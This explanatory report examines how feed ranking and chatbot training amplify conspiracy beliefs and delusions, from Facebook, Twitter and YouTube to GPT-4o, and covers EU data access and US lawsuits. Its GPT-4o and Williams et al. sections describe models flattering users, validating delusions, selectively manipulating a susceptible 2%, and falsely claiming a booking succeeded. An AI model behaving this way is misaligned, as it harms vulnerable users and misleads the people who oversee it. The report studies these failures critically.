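Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn about something similar. One of his site's most successful posts was "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Its articles on animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. BuzzFeed was losing traffic, which gave Peretti a motive to complain, but Facebook's data scientists agreed with him, writing that misinformation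 and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

Publishers and politicians also changed what they posted. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the new formula had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. An experiment that gives a few thousand people a different feed can't detect this effect, because everyone they follow is still writing for the old feed. The small effects in the 2020 experiments on Facebook may therefore understate the effect of a ranking formula once a whole country has adapted to it.

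Facebook's staff found a partial remedy in one part of the formula, which promoted posts likely to be shared or commented on further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing its influence on posts about health and civic matters limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. This is good evidence that the formula's target was part of the problem, although Hagey and Horwitz don't say how much the spread fell. When an employee proposed extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but, by her account, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning if it significantly reduced the interactions the formula was designed to increase.

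The formula achieved some of what Zuckerberg had promised. Users found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, and the fall in comments slowed. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feed had declined.

### Asking people what they want

A company could instead show people what they say they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this with 806 American users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, saying how each made them feel and whether they wanted to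 see more like it.

The table compares Twitter's choices with the newest tweets, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Effect of the engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's opponents or their own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
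| Reader wants to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking overall, but they liked its political choices less than tweets chosen only for being new. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so it was holding their attention partly with political tweets they would rather not have seen. This counts against the defence that an engagement ranking simply gives people what they want.

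Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, choosing the ten that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

When a person liked several tweets equally, the researchers chose the ones without hostility first. This small change greatly reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided. But they had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had already selected half of them, so a platform with millions of tweets might get a different result.

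A feed based on stated preferences could still serve a conspiracy theorist badly, because a man who believes the moon landing was faked will probably say he wants more videos about it.

### Demoting borderline videos

YouTube's main remedy for conspiracy theories was a separate penalty, added to the ranking in January 2019. YouTube said it would recommend fewer borderline videos, such as those making flat-earth claims, promoting phony miracle cures or giving false accounts of the September 11 attacks. It didn't remove the videos and could still recommend them to the channels' subscribers. The penalty relied on the company's human evaluators, up to nine of whom judged each video they assessed.

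In June, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that watch time of such videos from recommendations had fallen by more than 50% in the United States. In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* put the fall at 70%, comparing four weeks in September and October with the start of the year.

The 70% drop covers only viewing that began with a recommended video from a channel the viewer didn't subscribe to. Suppose Americans had watched 100 hours of borderline videos, 40 of them after such a recommendation. A 70% drop would remove 28 of those 40 hours and leave 72 of the original 100. YouTube said borderline videos made up a fraction of 1% of American viewing, but it didn't say how much total viewing of them had fallen.

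*A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*, which Guillaume Chaslot co-wrote, checked the company's claim from outside. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, a program collected the first 20 "up next" recommendations beside the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels, for a total of more than eight million recommendations. Software then used each video's transcript, title, description and comments to estimate how likely the video was to promote a conspiracy theory.

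At the end of 2018, nearly 10% of the recommendations were conspiratorial. That share fell to 3% by early June 2019, which broadly supports YouTube's account. But recommendations beside popular videos reach more people, so the researchers also calculated a share that gave those recommendations more weight. By this measure, conspiracy videos became more common again after May 2019, and by early 2020 they were only 40% less common than when YouTube announced the change.

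The company's 70% and the researchers' 40% can both be right, because the company measured time spent watching and the researchers measured what YouTube recommended. If viewers also became less likely to click on the remaining recommendations, watch time would fall further than the number of recommendations. The researchers' program had no viewing history, so it couldn't show whether recommendations had improved for someone who already watched conspiracy videos.

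YouTube seems to have acted largely against particular channels. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of the conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 later supplied less than 0.5%. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from less than 0.5% to 25%. The researchers suspected that YouTube allowed more borderline videos from these larger channels because it trusted them. Alternatively, the researchers' software may have made more mistakes with such channels because it relied heavily on viewers' comments, and even a sober documentary about the pyramids may attract many comments about aliens.

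The demotion also worked much better on some subjects than on others. The researchers found few recommended videos about the three examples YouTube had named, and none that spread conspiracy theories about the new coronavirus, but YouTube still recommended videos about QAnon and end-of-the-world prophecies. The researchers concluded that YouTube had the technical means to stop recommending conspiracy theories, and that it was choosing which ones to demote.

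People continued to complain after the change. For Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report*, volunteers reported 3,362 videos they regretted watching between July 2020 and May 2021, and 71% of the reports were about videos YouTube had recommended. That share alone is weak evidence against the recommendations, since about 70% of all viewing on YouTube came from them, according to a figure cited in the study of conspiracy videos. Mozilla also argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of its users' well-being, despite what it says about satisfaction.

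Nobody measured whether the demotion changed what viewers believed. It was best suited to protecting people who had not yet found a conspiracy channel. People who already subscribed to one stayed subscribed, much as people who switched off X's algorithm kept following the accounts it had led them to.

### Removing QAnon

Facebook went further with QAnon, removing hundreds of groups in August 2020 and banning every page and group that represented the movement in October. A ban stops a platform from recommending such groups to users like the invented Carol Smith, but it doesn't make existing members give up the theory.

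Many followers moved to Telegram, Gab and Parler, which removed much less content. After Reddit banned its main QAnon forum in 2018, some members had likewise regrouped on Voat, a site with very little moderation. The people who move are probably the most committed, and in their new forum they are less likely to meet anyone who disagrees.

The net effect therefore depends on how many people the ban keeps from joining and how many members it sends somewhere harsher, and both are hard to measure. Suppose a banned group had 1,000 members and would have gained 300 more in the next year. If 200 members move to a harsher forum and the rest lose interest, the ban has kept 300 people from joining and perhaps helped 800 members, but may have made the other 200 worse. Counting only the posts left on Facebook would miss that harm and make the ban look like a complete success.

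### How GPT-4o came to flatter

A chatbot company can also make its product worse by accident when it changes what it trains for. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. A week later, OpenAI explained that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

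Some invented numbers show how this can happen. An honest reply to a user's business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs count for 20% of the total, the honest reply wins:

honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66.

If thumbs ratings make up half of the total score, the flattering reply beats the honest one by 0.75 to 0.65. It takes the lead when thumbs ratings reach a third of the total. This can happen without anyone deciding that the chatbot should flatter people, and the main signal still scores the honest reply higher whatever the weighting.

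OpenAI wrote that the resulting model, besides praising people, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. For someone in the early stages of paranoia or mania, these behaviours are more worrying than excessive praise.

OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. The results of its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. In effect, it had used approval both to train the model and to check the result.

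OpenAI could see by the Sunday after the release that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

That longer view should discourage some flattery, because someone who enjoys a compliment today may be annoyed next month if his business fails. But it also brings back the incentive to make people easier to satisfy, which Krueger and colleagues warned of.

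It would be very hard to tell whether withdrawing the update prevented any illness, because the update was in full use for only about three days. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users, and at Scott Alexander's looser rate of 1 case in 10,000 people a year, about 410 cases would begin among them in any three days. If the update had raised the rate by half, it would have added about 200 cases, scattered across the world and noticed weeks later.

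GPT-4o was still prone to sycophancy after OpenAI withdrew the update and restored the earlier version. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the problem "for a while" before the update. The update therefore can't explain all the delusional spirals of 2025, some of which lasted for months.

### Manipulating only those who respond

A model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can learn worse behavior than general flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated users six months before OpenAI's update. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated Llama's replies with a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained Llama on those ratings, let it talk to more users, and repeated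 the process.

In one setting, the user tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as returning to drugs, and approves if the chatbot encourages it. After a few rounds of training, the model encouraged the temptation. In another, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and fails, but the user can't see the error. The model learned to say that it had made the booking.

In these first tests, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made most users independent and had them reward sensible advice. Only 2% were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded it for encouraging them. The model learned to identify this 2% from the background information it had about each user. It encouraged harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

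This is a clear case of the psychiatrists' worry about averages. Suppose the trained model gives harmful advice to all of the 2% of users who are susceptible and to nobody else. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful advice, and will otherwise typically see a case or two. A standard test may be even less useful, because its questions don't contain the personal details that trigger the behaviour. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

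Attempts to fix the problem only partly worked. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it in some runs. The model did better on the standard tests but behaved little better as a therapist. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the data. This often helped, but in the booking test the model stopped lying about the ticket and instead began to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

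The researchers also let the trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. This reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. That doesn't prove the model had such a motive, since its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. But it does mean a company can't rely on that reasoning to reveal when such a model is giving harmful advice.

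The experiment's users were all simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. Real people press the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for many reasons, and usually don't press them at all. A company would also combine these ratings with other signals, as OpenAI did. The experiment shows that a model can learn to target a small group if that group rewards it for doing so. Nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that GPT-4o learned to do this.

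Training on ratings from paid raters removes one part of the danger. The model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general. When it is trained on users' feedback, it may have their history and can learn what pleases each kind of person.

### Attention or approval?

In the therapy setting, each conversation ended after a single reply, so training didn't reward the model for keeping people talking or bringing them back. It still learned to manipulate them. Training for engagement therefore can't be the only cause of the problem in chatbots. A company that removed every measure of attention from its training could still produce a chatbot that flatters users if it rewarded approval.

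Engagement may still have played a part in the GPT-4o episode. When OpenAI tests new versions, it looks at "usage patterns" as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If it launched whichever version people used most, it would be selecting for engagement even if the training didn't reward it, as in the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues tested.

The clearest common cause is that both kinds of company reward their systems for how users respond. Clicks, minutes spent, comments and ratings all measure what someone did or felt, and promoting a false belief can increase any of them. But the effects also depend on which responses the companies reward. Facebook's formula favoured arguments between users, while training a chatbot on approval can discourage it from arguing with the user. This may help explain why people so often complain about anger in feeds and flattery from chatbots.

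Critics often blame advertising, because it turns attention into money. Facebook, which owned Instagram, earned nearly all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020 from advertising. ChatGPT carried no advertisements in April 2025, so they can't have been the direct cause of its flattery then. OpenAI began testing them in early 2026 for users who pay little or nothing, so ChatGPT now has income from both subscriptions and advertising.

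The two kinds of income reward different behaviour. Suppose each message costs a company one cent to answer. A subscriber pays $20 a month, while an advertiser pays 1.5 cents per message:

| Messages in a month | Profit from a subscriber | Profit from advertising |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | $17 | $1.50 |
| 3,000 | −$10 | $15 |

With these invented figures, the company would prefer its subscribers to write less and its other users to write more. Advertising, unlike a flat monthly fee, therefore gives the company a reason to prolong conversations.

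A company that sells subscriptions loses the whole $20 if a customer cancels, so it wants people to feel they can't do without the product. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as their closest friend is unlikely to cancel. Charging for a chatbot may therefore reduce the incentive to keep people up all night using it, but leave the incentive to make them attached. Free users complicate this, because the company hopes some of them will subscribe.

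### What later models changed

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's standard model in August 2025. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies. The company updated the model again on October 3, after working with more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote model answers or graded replies. OpenAI estimated the effects as follows:

| Subject | Fall in undesired replies in actual use, compared with GPT-5 in August | Fall in difficult test cases, compared with GPT-4o |
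|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% |

Clinicians graded the difficult cases and found a smaller improvement. If GPT-4o gave 100 undesired replies, GPT-5 should have given fewer than 75 in August, and a further fall of 65% would leave about 26. That would be 74% fewer than GPT-4o, but the clinicians found only 39% fewer. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI chose the test cases for their difficulty and the improvement may be larger in ordinary conversations. Language models graded the new tests of prohibited content described in OpenAI's technical addendum.

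The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time. Some of that disagreement is reasonable, since one psychiatrist might want a chatbot to contradict a frightened man directly, while another might want it to acknowledge the fear first and correct the belief later. OpenAI's published example does both. When a user says he thinks aircraft are stealing his thoughts, the chatbot tells him that no outside force can do this, then offers ways to calm down.

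Outside researchers also found an improvement. When Moore and colleagues replayed real delusional conversations, GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies about a third as often as GPT-4o. The change in training therefore appears to have changed ChatGPT's replies considerably. But all these figures are counts of replies. Replies that don't endorse delusions are probably better for users, but nobody has published evidence that fewer people became ill after October 2025.

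OpenAI also moved sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take a break. These measures could help even if the model were no less sycophantic, for example by getting someone to go to sleep. But because OpenAI made several changes at about the same time, an outsider couldn't tell which of them had worked.

### The end of GPT-4o

Many users didn't think GPT-5 was an improvement, and their protests soon persuaded OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life".

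OpenAI removed the restored model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). If ChatGPT still had about 800 million users, that was around 800,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found its replacement cold. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

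Users objected to losing GPT-4o for practical as well as emotional reasons. The Decoder describes a study of 1,482 posts from the first protest, under the slogan #Keep4o. About 27% showed an emotional attachment to the model, while about 13% came from people who had built it into their work and found GPT-5 less creative or less subtle. The protest grew because users felt that OpenAI had taken the choice away from them. The posts came from people who had joined a campaign, so the percentages don't describe GPT-4o's users in general.

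In May 2026 the campaigners set out their case in #Keep4o Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026), which draws on 645 survey responses and more than 1,300 personal testimonies. They want OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying customers or sell access to it separately. The testimonies are evidence that many people felt helped by the model and missed it badly, but they can't show how many of those people it also misled.

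OpenAI wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offer a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A chatbot can be warm without agreeing with the user, just as a nurse can kindly tell a patient that nobody has put a transmitter in his tooth. But users who ask for a warmer chatbot may also want one that agrees with them, and their ratings may not show whether they missed the warmth or the agreement.

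## Who can inspect these systems, and who answers for harm?

Most of the figures on whether newer chatbots are safer come from the companies that make them. Outsiders need data to check those figures, and families who want compensation need evidence and a law that lets them sue. Researchers find chatbots harder to study than feeds, but chatbot makers may be easier to sue than the companies that run feeds.

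### Public recommendations and private chats

Anyone with a browser can see what YouTube recommends beside a video, and a program can save thousands of these lists a day. Researchers could therefore audit YouTube without its cooperation and check its claims about conspiracy videos.

A chatbot has no such list. Its replies depend on the user's messages, so a researcher studying what it tells people with paranoia has to obtain their conversations, simulate such a user or rely on the company's figures. Donated logs have come mostly from people who were harmed, simulated users may not behave like ill people, and companies choose which figures to publish.

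Researchers could improve on the donated logs by recruiting users regardless of whether they have been harmed. ChatGPT lets people download their history, so a team could ask 2,000 randomly chosen heavy users to share theirs and answer a psychiatric questionnaire. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, only one or two would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The sample would mostly show how chatbots talk to heavy users who stay well, the comparison missing from the study of 19 people's logs.

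Old chatbots are easier to study than old feeds. Nobody can recreate YouTube's recommendations from 2016, because they depended on that year's videos, viewers and software. Researchers can rerun an old conversation through a language model years later, as the replay tests did with GPT-4o, but the company decides how long outsiders can use the model.

### Europe's right to data

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two kinds of access under Article 40. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to mental well-being, and to judge whether a company's remedies are adequate. Other researchers,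 including those at nonprofits, can use publicly accessible data from the service.

The rules for requesting internal data took effect only in October 2025. By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most applicants wanted data from social media platforms.

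The European Commission brought ChatGPT under these rules on August 31, 2026, by classing it as a very large search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so as of December 2026 researchers can't yet use those duties to obtain its data.

Even in January, the duties may not cover the conversations that matter most here. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and many chats involve no search. Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the DSA should apply if a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not if they discuss whom to vote for. By the same reasoning, it may not apply when a woman asks ChatGPT whether her employer is spying on her. Vermeulen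 and Lemoine think the duties might still cover such chats, because OpenAI must also assess the risks of "related systems" and the chat function might count as one.

The right to public data will do little for research on delusions, because conversations with chatbots are private. Internal data could be much more useful. Researchers might ask how often ChatGPT endorsed delusions before and after an update, or request the results of tests OpenAI had already run. But access to existing data doesn't let researchers assign users to different models, which would be the best way to show causation.

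The DSA also requires an independent audit every year. But companies choose their own auditors, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the contract a reason to be lenient (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*).

Researchers in the United States have no equivalent right. The Federal Trade Commission can demand information from companies, and in September 2025 it ordered seven, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. Outside researchers can't see the answers unless the commission publishes them.

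### What courts can obtain

Courts have sometimes obtained records that researchers could not. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. The coroner at her inquest, Andrew Walker, concluded in September 2022 that she had died while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". In her last six months she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts, and about 2,100 of them (13%) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Walker found that algorithms had shown her some of the material without her asking for it, and that the material had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way.

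The inquest examined what one vulnerable girl had seen, whereas most experiments on feeds measure average effects on healthy volunteers. But Walker could not know what would have happened to the girl without Instagram, and an inquest doesn't decide whether a company is legally liable. The inquest also took nearly five years, partly because the companies were slow to provide evidence. The Online Safety Act 2023 now lets the British regulator Ofcom help coroners by demanding information about a dead child's use of a platform.

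Lawsuits can also give outsiders access to chat logs. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, federal judges ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. If one in 10,000 showed signs of psychosis, there would be 2,000 in the sample. But psychiatrists can't study the logs, because the newspaper's lawyers may use them only for the lawsuit.

A bereaved family may find the whole conversation in the user's account. Charbel Habib is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*) that the words "eudaimonia" (ancient Greek for a life well lived) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. Habib believes ChatGPT persuaded Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The logs can show what ChatGPT wrote,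 but not how much it influenced Mathias.

### The shield for other people's posts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, says that an online service shall not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. If a man posts a video falsely accusing a baker of poisoning customers, the baker can sue the man but not YouTube. Congress passed the law after a New York court ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. The court had held an online service, Prodigy, responsible for a user's post partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards.

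Section 230 doesn't mention recommendations, so it is unclear whether the law still protects a company that promotes a harmful post. The Supreme Court declined to settle this in Gonzalez v. Google in May 2023. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed by terrorists in Paris in 2015, had argued that YouTube helped Islamic State by recommending its videos. But the court had decided in a related case, Twitter v. Taamneh, that platforms did not aid a terrorist attack merely by recommending such material in the same way as other content. That left the family with almost no claim, whether or not Section 230 applied.

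In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against TikTok, which had recommended a video of a dangerous challenge to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson. She died after attempting it. About eight weeks before the ruling, the Supreme Court had described a platform's selection of posts as expressive activity that the First Amendment can protect. The appeals court reasoned that if the selection is TikTok's own expression, Section 230 doesn't cover it, because that law protects platforms only for information from someone else. The judges stressed that Nylah had not searched for the video, and TikTok might have had a better defence if she had.

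A different appeals court reached the opposite result in M.P. v. Meta (2025). After a white supremacist murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, the daughter of one victim argued that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised him. Most of the judges held that ranking posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 barred her claims. They also found that her complaint did not adequately connect the killer's use of Facebook with his crime. She would have had trouble even without Section 230, because she needed evidence of what he saw and how it changed him.

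### Suing over the design

Other plaintiffs avoided Section 230 by suing over features that companies built themselves. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, which they said encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously fast. An appeals court let the case proceed because the claim concerned Snap's own design and did not depend on what users posted.

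This approach succeeded before a Los Angeles jury in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, blamed the platforms for an addiction that began in her childhood and for making her mental health worse. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling and autoplaying videos, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social* (2026) reports. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

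Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed on July 7 and YouTube on July 13. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), YouTube had argued at trial that it wasn't a social media platform, and both companies had repeatedly objected that the evidence involved content that Section 230 protects. That objection could matter on appeal because a jury can't easily separate an endless feed from the posts in it.

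The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case the state brought over harm to children. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too. In August, Meta settled with state attorneys general over similar claims.

These cases could affect thousands of others, but they are a poor guide to claims about conspiracy beliefs. A plaintiff who blames a feed for lost sleep can sue over its design without mentioning what the videos contained, since an endless feed of cooking videos could also keep her awake. If she instead blames the feed for convincing her that Satanists run the government, she has to discuss the content, and Section 230 becomes a serious obstacle again. A man whose mania worsened because a feed kept him up might therefore have a better case than a man whom the same feed converted to QAnon.

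### The chatbot's own words

Section 230 protects a service from claims over information that comes from "another information content provider", which the law defines as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. When ChatGPT told Ms. A, the woman looking for her dead brother, that she wasn't crazy, no other user had written the sentence. At the Gonzalez hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a program that writes its own poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's material and falls outside the law's protection. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said it doesn't cover such output.

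A company could reply that the model learned from other people's writing and that the user's message prompted the answer. Courts often ask whether a service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. A company would therefore have a better defence if its chatbot copied a false accusation word for word from a website than if the chatbot invented it. In many delusional spirals, the user supplies a suspicion and the chatbot adds the supposed evidence. The man who asked about his Chinese food receipt, for example, got back a list of hidden messages that the chatbot had written.

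European regulators faced a similar question when they classified ChatGPT. Platform law usually protects companies from liability for their users' content. As Stan explains, calling ChatGPT a platform would therefore have implied that a model's output comes from someone else.

Chatbot companies can also invoke the First Amendment. Character Technologies did so in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a lawsuit over Character.AI, its product for talking to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, alleging that the product had drawn him into a harmful relationship with one of the characters. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's speech and not relying on Section 230.

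In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product in claims about its design, but not in claims about the ideas it expressed. The ruling was preliminary, so Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

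The two defences are hard to combine. To use Section 230, the company has to argue that the harmful words came from somebody else, but its free-speech defence is stronger if the words express its own choices. In Anderson, TikTok lost Section 230 protection because the judges considered its recommendations to be its own expression.

### The cases against OpenAI

By July 2026, users and families had filed more than two dozen lawsuits over long conversations with ChatGPT, according to *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026). Many are now part of one coordinated proceeding in California. On December 1, KQED reported that the families were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

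Several of the cases involve delusions. Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old from Alabama, began using ChatGPT for emails and expenses in December 2024 and died in June 2025. Her family alleges that GPT-4o fed her grandiose religious delusions and encouraged her suicide. The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son in August 2025, alleges that ChatGPT strengthened his paranoid belief that she was plotting against him. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to hand over the full conversations, so even a family with a lawyer can't always get the evidence.

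Some plaintiffs had a psychiatric diagnosis before the conversations they blame. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that he told ChatGPT about intense delusions. He claims that, because it lacked safeguards, ChatGPT drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In another case, the plaintiff argues that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

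An existing illness doesn't automatically defeat such a claim. American courts generally hold that someone who negligently injures an unusually fragile person must pay for the full injury, even if a healthier person would have suffered less. But the plaintiff must first show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. A user's messages to a chatbot may help to show this, because they can contain a plain warning of a kind that a feed seldom receives. For example, a man might write that he has bipolar disorder and hasn't slept for three nights, though perhaps no employee would read the message.

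In some lawsuits, OpenAI's defense resembles the view that people bring their troubles with them. When Adam Raine's parents sued over his death at 16, the company replied that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times. In a Florida case over a mass shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's widow told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

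Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. Their examples of harm include encouraging paranoia and delusions. A state that sues over false advertising generally has to prove that the company misled the public, which is easier than proving that a chatbot made a particular person ill.

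The states also describe sycophancy as a way to increase engagement and make users dependent. That will be harder to prove if they have to show that OpenAI intended it, since the company blames the way it combined several training signals.

### Proving the cause in one person

In a civil case, the plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not contributed to the harm. Statistics may not be enough, even if chatbots do cause some psychosis. Suppose again that they raise the yearly risk from 3 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. Of every four users who become psychotic, three would have become ill anyway, so the chance that the chatbot caused any one case is

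(4 − 3) / 4 = 25%.

If all four sued with only this evidence, they should all lose, even though the chatbot made one of them ill. Letting them all win would make the company pay for three illnesses it did not cause. The chance that a chatbot caused a particular person's illness reaches 50% only when chatbots double the risk. Some American courts have asked for evidence of a doubling in cases about drugs and chemicals.

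The calculation treats the four users as identical, but chat logs can show how they differ. One may have asked for recipes while another spent 300 hours discussing a secret mission. A plaintiff's lawyer can cite the second user's logs, and the defence can cite evidence that he was already ill. The calculation also leaves out people who would have become ill anyway but whose illness the chatbot made worse. They might still win damages for the additional harm.

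### California's law and the case against liability

California was among the first states to write rules for companion chatbots. Its law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It exempts some products, such as customer service bots. The operator must make clear that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think it is. The operator must also have a procedure for preventing suicidal content and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

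The law has no specific provision on delusions. A chatbot would not break the law's rules on suicide by telling a user that his neighbours had planted microphones in his ceiling. The break reminders might help someone who was losing sleep, but the law requires them only for minors.

Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* argues that such laws will backfire, drawing on an essay by the law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh. They think a company that can't predict which conversations will end in tragedy will protect itself by giving out a hotline number at the first sign of distress, or by ending the conversation. Some users already know the number and will feel ashamed or dismissed, and they may then turn to places with less support. Miers and Yeh also cite a study of about 1,000 Replika users, 30 of whom said the chatbot had helped them avoid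 suicide.

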